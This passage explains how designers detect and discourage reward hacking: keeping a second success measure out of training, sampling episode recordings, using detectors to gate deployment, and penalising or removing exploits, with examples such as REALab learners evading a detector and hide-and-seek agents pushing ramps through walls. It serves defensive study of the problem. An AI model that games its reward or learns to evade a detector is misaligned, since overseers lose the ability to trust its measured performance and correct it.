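A designer can check for reward hacking without any of these algorithms by recording a second measure of success and keeping it out of training. Kumar and colleagues also distinguish the measure used for evaluation from the feedback used for training. The second measure can be one that is too slow or expensive to train on, such as a monthly survey of commuters for a traffic controller that trains on average speed. If the designer adds the survey to the reward, it becomes part of the proxy and the designer needs another check.

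Watching the learner can reveal exploits that no measure was designed to catch. If an exploit occurs in 1 per cent of episodes, a random sample of 100 recordings has a 63 per cent chance of including it, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. An automatic detector can check many more recordings, but using its output as a penalty teaches the learner to evade it, as happened in REALab. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy the system. The learner then gets no reward for escaping detection, although developers who keep retraining until a version passes would still, to some extent, be selecting for evasion.

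Once people know about an exploit, they can often discourage it with a penalty, as Metoyer did for each use of the reset action. The penalty must outweigh the reward from the exploit, and the program must detect every use. Removing the exploit avoids both difficulties but may leave other exploits in place. After OpenAI's researchers closed off the hide-and-seek playground, the hiders learned to push ramps through its outer wall. Neither method works against an exploit that nobody has noticed. The StarCraft team could close its loophole only after watching the battles.
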